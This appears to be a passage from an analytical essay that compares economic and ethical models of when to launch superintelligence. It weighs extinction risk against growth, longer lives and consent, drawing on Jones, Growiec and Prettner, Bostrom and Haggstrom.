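Other people value humanity's survival for its own sake, or think that we owe our descendants a future. These are reasonable grounds for delay, but anyone who relies on them accepts Barnett's point that the case is not purely utilitarian. On a person-affecting view, a takeover that killed everyone would be just as bad whatever the AIs did next. Barnett agrees that it would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but he thinks that if the risk is low, they have more to gain from faster medical progress.

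### Higher living standards

A government might care mostly about making people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk it should accept for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, consumption grows at a rate g while people use AI, but each year of use carries a risk δ that everyone dies. People choose the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. Expected welfare is then proportional to

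exp(−δT) × u(c₀ × exp(gT)),

where c₀ is today's consumption per person and u(c) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c.

Another year of AI raises consumption by a proportion g, but it also brings a chance δ of losing everything that makes life worth living. The two balance when

v(c) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using AI while v is below g/δ and stop when v reaches that level.

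Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption (v is about 6). With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and people should use AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. With a 2% risk, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption, so they should stop at once.

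How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of 2.7, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so consumption has to grow by only 57%. The table shows the results for a 1% yearly risk.

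| Risk aversion (γ) | Increase in consumption | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks as illustrations, and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to distinguish between them. Yet with logarithmic utility, that difference determines whether it is worth using AI for 40 years (at 1%) or not at all (at 2%).

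Rich and poor people could also disagree about whether to use AI even if they agree on how dangerous it is. If γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth, someone with average American consumption should start using it only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much.

Jones's model leaves out growth without AI, which makes stopping look worse than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that the economy grows by 2% a year when AI is off and the risk builds up over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to use AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

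Jones's model also leaves out safety progress. He suggests it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and then apply his calculation. Houlden modeled a six-month pause that cut a 1% yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause improved welfare only if risk aversion was low. In the other cases, postponing the growth reduced welfare more than the extra safety increased it.

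### Why longer lives change the answer

If γ is 2, Jones's formula gives average American consumption today a utility of 6 and infinite consumption a utility of 7, so no amount of wealth could make life more than a sixth better. Extra years of life do not have this limit, because each new year is worth about as much as the last.

A second version of the model shows the difference. People choose once, either to never use AI or to use it permanently and accept a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

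| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Doubling life expectancy is worth far more than infinite wealth if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is 2 or 3. With Jones's discounting, all of a person's future years are together worth as much as 50 years today at the current death rate. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy, raises that to 67 years. Even if AI had no effect on consumption, it would take a 25% risk of extinction to cancel that gain.

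The effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if life expectancy stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also doubles life expectancy. One reason for the increase is that Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. But in a simpler example with a constant number of births, a utilitarian who didn't discount would still accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

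The apparent conflict between these results and *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people could wait 50 years for a safer launch and still get the longer lives, someone who cared equally about all generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. The 91% is therefore a reason not to give up AI forever, but it isn't a reason to hurry.

Jones's low figures for wealth depend on the upper limit to utility, which is open to doubt. Houlden mentions Trammell's objection that the limit may rise as people invent new things to buy. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could have bought modern medicine. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental abilities, whose value need not diminish. If so, superintelligence could improve life by much more than a sixth.

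Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and those who do should accept less risk than his tables allow.

### How much depends on the model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare a world with 1.75% growth to one in which AI takes over and growth reaches 30%. They discount future well-being by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45%. It falls to 0.28% with their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, and to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2, roughly one four-thousandth of Jones's 4.9%.

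This gap arises mainly because the papers value life differently. Jones bases its value on what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. The last column of the table uses Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates with Jones's value of life.

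| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Anyone who valued life at 47,000 years of consumption would give up nearly all their money to avoid a tiny risk of death, but people do not behave this way when they drive or choose a job. The limits of a fraction of a percent are therefore hard to defend as a measure of what people want for themselves. But Growiec and Prettner warn that choices about personal risk may be a poor guide to extinction. A person who dies taking a personal risk can leave children behind, which is impossible if humanity goes extinct.

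In both models, higher risk aversion (γ) greatly reduces the acceptable risk. Most estimates of γ for individuals are above 1. But a few political leaders or company executives may make the decision for everyone, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble. Someone with a γ of 0.7 who accepted Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions would launch advanced AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

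Discounting can also justify a launch that is certain to cause extinction. With a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner would accept such a launch if extinction came at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of total value, so losing it is no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction today. On an impersonal view without discounting, the same launch would be one of the worst decisions anyone could make.

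Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, if nobody could stop AI, people with logarithmic utility should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even after this sacrifice, 30% growth would return them to their original consumption within seven years. Current spending on AI safety is close to 0% of world consumption, which Growiec and Prettner consider a colossal underinvestment.

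Their main calculations leave out any reduction in state risks. They point out that a constant background hazard acts like a higher discount rate, and that AI would be more attractive if it lowered that hazard, though AI might raise the hazard instead. The effect can be large because preventing a catastrophe, like curing a disease, gives people more years of life. With a risk aversion of 1.5, ending a background hazard of 0.1% a year would raise the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to 3.5%. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.001% a year, it would rise only to 0.31%.

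## Deaths from aging and disease during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. If he is right, each year of delay would result in the deaths of people who might otherwise have lived for centuries.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe. The heart patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease before long without it, and a successful operation would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

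Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a global ban on developing superhuman AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Unlike in an extinction, people who die one by one can leave descendants, but this difference counts for little on the person-affecting view that his paper adopts.

### Now or never

In Bostrom's first model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

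(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, which would still kill people who don't age.

The result depends heavily on a cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

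The 97% figure does not justify launching at a high risk if people can wait for a lower one. A patient facing certain death from a disease might accept an operation with a 50% death rate, but would still prefer to wait a year if the rate would fall to 45% and the disease was unlikely to kill them in the meantime.

### Choosing a date

The second model lets people choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ the death rate after a success (1/1,400). The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at the rate s. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

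(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀exp(−st))/m₁

years. The first part is the average time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the break-even risk:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Bostrom's 10% annual safety improvement means that each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so s is about 0.105. The break-even risk is 18.6%. The best wait is 9.4 years if the launch risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%.

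At a launch risk of 18.6%, another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by about 2.4% of its current value. In that year, 2.5% of people would die. The small difference between these percentages is the value of an extra year of ordinary life before the launch.

This break-even risk is almost 20 times the 1% risk that is best for the survival of civilization. The two calculations are nearly the same, but individuals die at a rate of 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, whereas the background hazard to civilization may be 0.1% a year. That would make waiting 25 times as dangerous for a person as for civilization.

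The table compares three launch dates for a risk that starts at 50%, with a background hazard of 0.1%.

| Launch date | Launch risk | People alive today who die first | Average years of life left | Civilization's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | none | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 | 81% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 61% | 565 | 95% |

Waiting 38 years is best for civilization, but it cuts the life expectancy that people alive today could have had by more than a third. Waiting nine years is better than launching immediately, both for civilization and for people alive today.

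Slow safety progress makes the conflict worse. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the break-even risk for individuals is 69%, so they would launch immediately even at 50%. From 95%, they would wait about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for this case, a typo that a commenter found by recalculating the results.)

Another commenter complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million-year lifespan would have favored an immediate launch in nearly every case. That is true if the only alternative is never launching, but not if the launch can be delayed. With 10% progress, even an infinite lifespan raises the break-even risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

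### The death rate

The 2.5% death rate matters much more than the 1,400 years, and it is too high for the next few decades. If 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, the death rate is about 0.8%. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left are equally likely to die in each year. Most of them will die when they are old, so fewer deaths occur in the early years and more later.

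The break-even formula still works if the death rate changes, as long as m₀ is the rate at launch. People alive today will be older by then, and if their death rate has risen to 1%, the break-even risk is 8%. The best wait is then 17 years instead of nine for a starting risk of 50%, and almost nine years instead of eight months for a starting risk of 20%.

Counting lives gives the same answer. Suppose a year's delay cuts the launch risk from 20% to 18%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 164 million lives on average. During the delay, 62 million people die, and an immediate launch, with its 80% chance of success, would have benefited about 50 million of them on average. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore wait that year.

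### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then drops the assumption that every year of life counts equally. With a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary remaining life is worth 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. The case for accepting extreme risks therefore depends mostly on years of life in the distant future.

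The table adds his assumptions one at a time, with 10% safety progress and his original death rate.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after success | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
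| The same, with risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but there is a limit to how much risk it can justify. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk could not exceed 34% even if life became infinitely good, because the better life would be after the launch, the more important it is to survive to enjoy it.

A higher discount rate can favor either a longer or a shorter delay. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, a higher rate favors waiting longer, because people care less about the extra centuries. If life would also be twice as good, a higher rate favors launching earlier, because people want the improvement sooner. In that case, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

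Risk aversion reflects the idea that an extra decade is worth more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would live to 1,390. Few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. At the level of risk aversion Bostrom takes from studies in health economics (γ = 0.26), a person would accept the coin flip only if winning made their remaining life at least two and a half times as long.

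This γ applies to years of life, and it is much lower than the values of 1 to 3 that Jones used for money. If it were 1, immediate death would be infinitely bad in Bostrom's formula, and nobody would accept any risk of it. The short waits in the table therefore depend on people being fairly willing to take risks with their lives.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. The next table uses the same formula for people with different death rates. It assumes that each person's rate stays constant, that years count equally and that safety improves by 10% a year.

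| Chance of dying per year | Break-even risk | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 24 years |
| 1% | 8% | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| 10% | 48% | 4 months |
| 50% | 82% | none |

Someone with a terminal illness could reasonably want a launch that would be reckless for almost everyone else. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so launching sooner would not make that person safer until they start to age.

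Bostrom points out that people with hard lives also have less to lose and more to gain. He therefore thinks that prioritarianism, the view that the worst off should get extra weight, favors an earlier launch. Suppose half of all people have a 0.5% chance of dying each year and the other half 4.5%. Counting the second group twice would raise today's break-even risk from 19% to 23%.

Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have, on average, fewer years left to wait for advanced AI than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the difference in age only partly offsets this.

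The old are less obviously worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom answers with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only enough for one of them. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived less so far. Bostrom concludes that total lifespan or years left is a better measure of how fortunate someone is than years already lived.

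But he measures how people would fare without superintelligence, and a failed launch would make other people very badly off. A child killed at ten would have had far less life than almost anyone who dies of old age. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives actually turn out therefore has a strong reason for caution, which counts against hurrying for the sake of the old.

### How soon people would live longer

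In Bostrom's timing model, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. But he expects clinical trials and slow distribution to delay medicines from weaker AI, and these would also delay a superintelligence's medicines, at least at first.

Better drug design alone saves little time, because new drugs still have to be tested. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went through months of trials. AlphaFold2 can predict a protein's shape, but developing a safe treatment takes many more steps. A trial of an anti-aging drug could take much longer than a vaccine trial, because researchers might have to follow people for years to learn whether they lived longer. A superintelligence might shorten testing by predicting a drug's effects accurately enough to replace some trials. Regulators would still have to trust its predictions, and factories would still have to make the drugs.

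A delay between success and effective treatments reduces the benefit of a launch but hardly changes the best date. Suppose the treatments always arrive 20 years after success. At Bostrom's death rate, 39% of the people alive at the launch die before the treatments arrive, and the average value of success falls from 1,400 years to about 865. But the break-even risk only drops from 18.6% to 18.3%, since the 20 years have to pass whenever the launch happens.

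The best launch date changes more if some of the work on treatments can happen before the launch. Researchers could use existing AI to find early signs that a drug slows aging, or governments could set up faster trials. If each year of delay shortened the later wait for treatments by six months, it would cause half as many deaths. The break-even risk would fall to about 10%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 50% would be about 15 years instead of nine.

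Narrower AI could have the same effect by halving death rates without any launch. Bostrom accepts that an anti-aging breakthrough, or even the expectation of one, could postpone the best launch date considerably. If people were confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten, and the launch risk might be minimal by then.

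One commenter objected that Bostrom analyzes many possible rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough. The omission is serious because a high chance would weaken the case for an early launch. In reply to another commenter, Bostrom wrote that progress on longevity had been slow but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counted this as another reason for any pause to come late.

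Even a complete cure for aging wouldn't necessarily remove the reason to launch. Suppose medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today. Someone who discounted the future by 3% a year and expected life to become twice as good would still launch once the risk fell to 11%. If the risk started at 50%, they would wait 14 years, compared with seven at Bostrom's original death rate.

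Several commenters suggested cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, freezing half of those who die would be like halving the death rate. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would favor a later launch. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

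The benefits might also reach only some people. If a tenth of the population got the treatments and everyone else lived as long as before, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be 77% if the only choice were to launch now or never. But people's interests would conflict sharply, because nine in ten would risk their lives without benefiting unless the launch helped them in some other way.

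### Whether people want to live for centuries

Few people choose cryonics, perhaps because most don't want very long lives, or perhaps only because they don't believe cryonics works. Another commenter noted that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority, and that many people regard wanting it as selfish or neurotic. The 97% figure doesn't apply to people who place no value on extra centuries of life.

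Bostrom considers the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. On this view, the old have little to gain or lose from a launch, while the young could lose decades, so people should wait much longer. He rejects it because the extra years would be healthy and shared with friends and family, unlike most people's old age today.

He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and people deciding on their behalf underestimated how much they valued the time. This is good evidence that people past 70 still value their lives, but not that they would risk the years they have left for a chance of centuries more. Patients who won't give up two months for excellent health may be very reluctant to risk all their remaining time.

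In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. Haggstrom is a Swedish mathematician who names Bostrom as a main influence on his views about AI. If he is right, Bostrom could reply that people are confused about what is good for them, but overruling them would be paternalistic. Haggstrom does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects exposing everyone to a 95% risk of death for the sake of longer lives.

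### Future generations

Haggstrom's other objection about preferences is that many people care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake. His argument covers only people who already exist, though, and Haggstrom also cares about future generations.

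Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong disagreed about how common concern for the future is. One pointed out that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. They concluded that concern for the future would have to be very strong to outweigh people's interest in their own lives.

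Another commenter's calculation suggests otherwise. The commenter worked out how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial launch risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 6%. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the longer wait raises civilization's chance of success from 81% to 93%.

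Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much later launch. Near the best launch date for individuals, waiting a little longer barely affects their life expectancy but makes a catastrophe much less likely. If people were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table, although waiting would not reduce the risk in cases where safety never improves.

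Under the person-affecting view, the model doesn't imply endless delay, because the launch risk falls during the wait. A group that should wait nine years today should wait eight years a year from now. This answers a critic who thought the view led to the absurd result that nobody would ever launch, because if the people alive now should wait three years, then the people alive next year should also wait three years.

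### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the launch risk to be read as the expected share of the population that dies. The commenter who raised the problem of endless waiting pointed out that, in a choice between launching now and never launching, this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying.

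The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the mass killing for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3% who survive the killing could have children and rebuild. On this view, only someone who cared solely about themselves could consistently accept the gamble and reject the killing.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also said that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. His third reply was that a lottery would give a few people enormous lifespans and leave the rest with nothing, which would trouble people who care about equality of outcomes.

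The first reply is fair, but as the commenter pointed out, the later models still allow launches at large risks. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% safety progress, the launch in the timing model comes when the risk is 32%. The second reply is weaker, because launching superintelligence is also something people do, and those who launched it at a 32% risk would share responsibility if it killed everyone. The third explains why someone might prefer the gamble, but only if they value equality so highly that they would rather everyone died than a few survived, and few egalitarians would go that far. The comparison shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a large risk of death. It doesn't prove that every risky launch is wrong, since people often accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits.

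### Consent

The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent, which matters in every real operation. Haggstrom argues in an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), that building superintelligence requires informed consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, since that would amount to a ban, but he would require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

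On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another critic, who thought the paper handed the patient's decision to a utilitarian planner. He said the patient presumably makes the final choice, and an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform that choice whoever makes it. He also expected that the real decision would not come from the most legitimate process. This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but a single launch would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, including those who refused.

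Bostrom's model can be used to estimate how people might vote if they thought only of themselves. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 0.15% chance of dying this year, and that the chance doubles every eight years. With 10% safety progress, this person's best wait would be about 15 years if the launch risk starts at 20%, and 19 years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom's averages give much shorter waits of eight months and nine years. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so nearly half of all people are younger than 30 and would generally want to wait even longer. A rule of majority consent could therefore delay the launch by a decade or more, even if no voter cared about future generations.

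Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of making it too easy to disown the paper's conclusions. The paper warns that its analysis does not support any particular policy, but it also advises moving quickly towards powerful AI and slowing down only near the end. Haggstrom fears that policymakers and company leaders will take this as permission to race. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might well quote the paper carelessly. He also wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and that he sees it as one of several moral views that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament".
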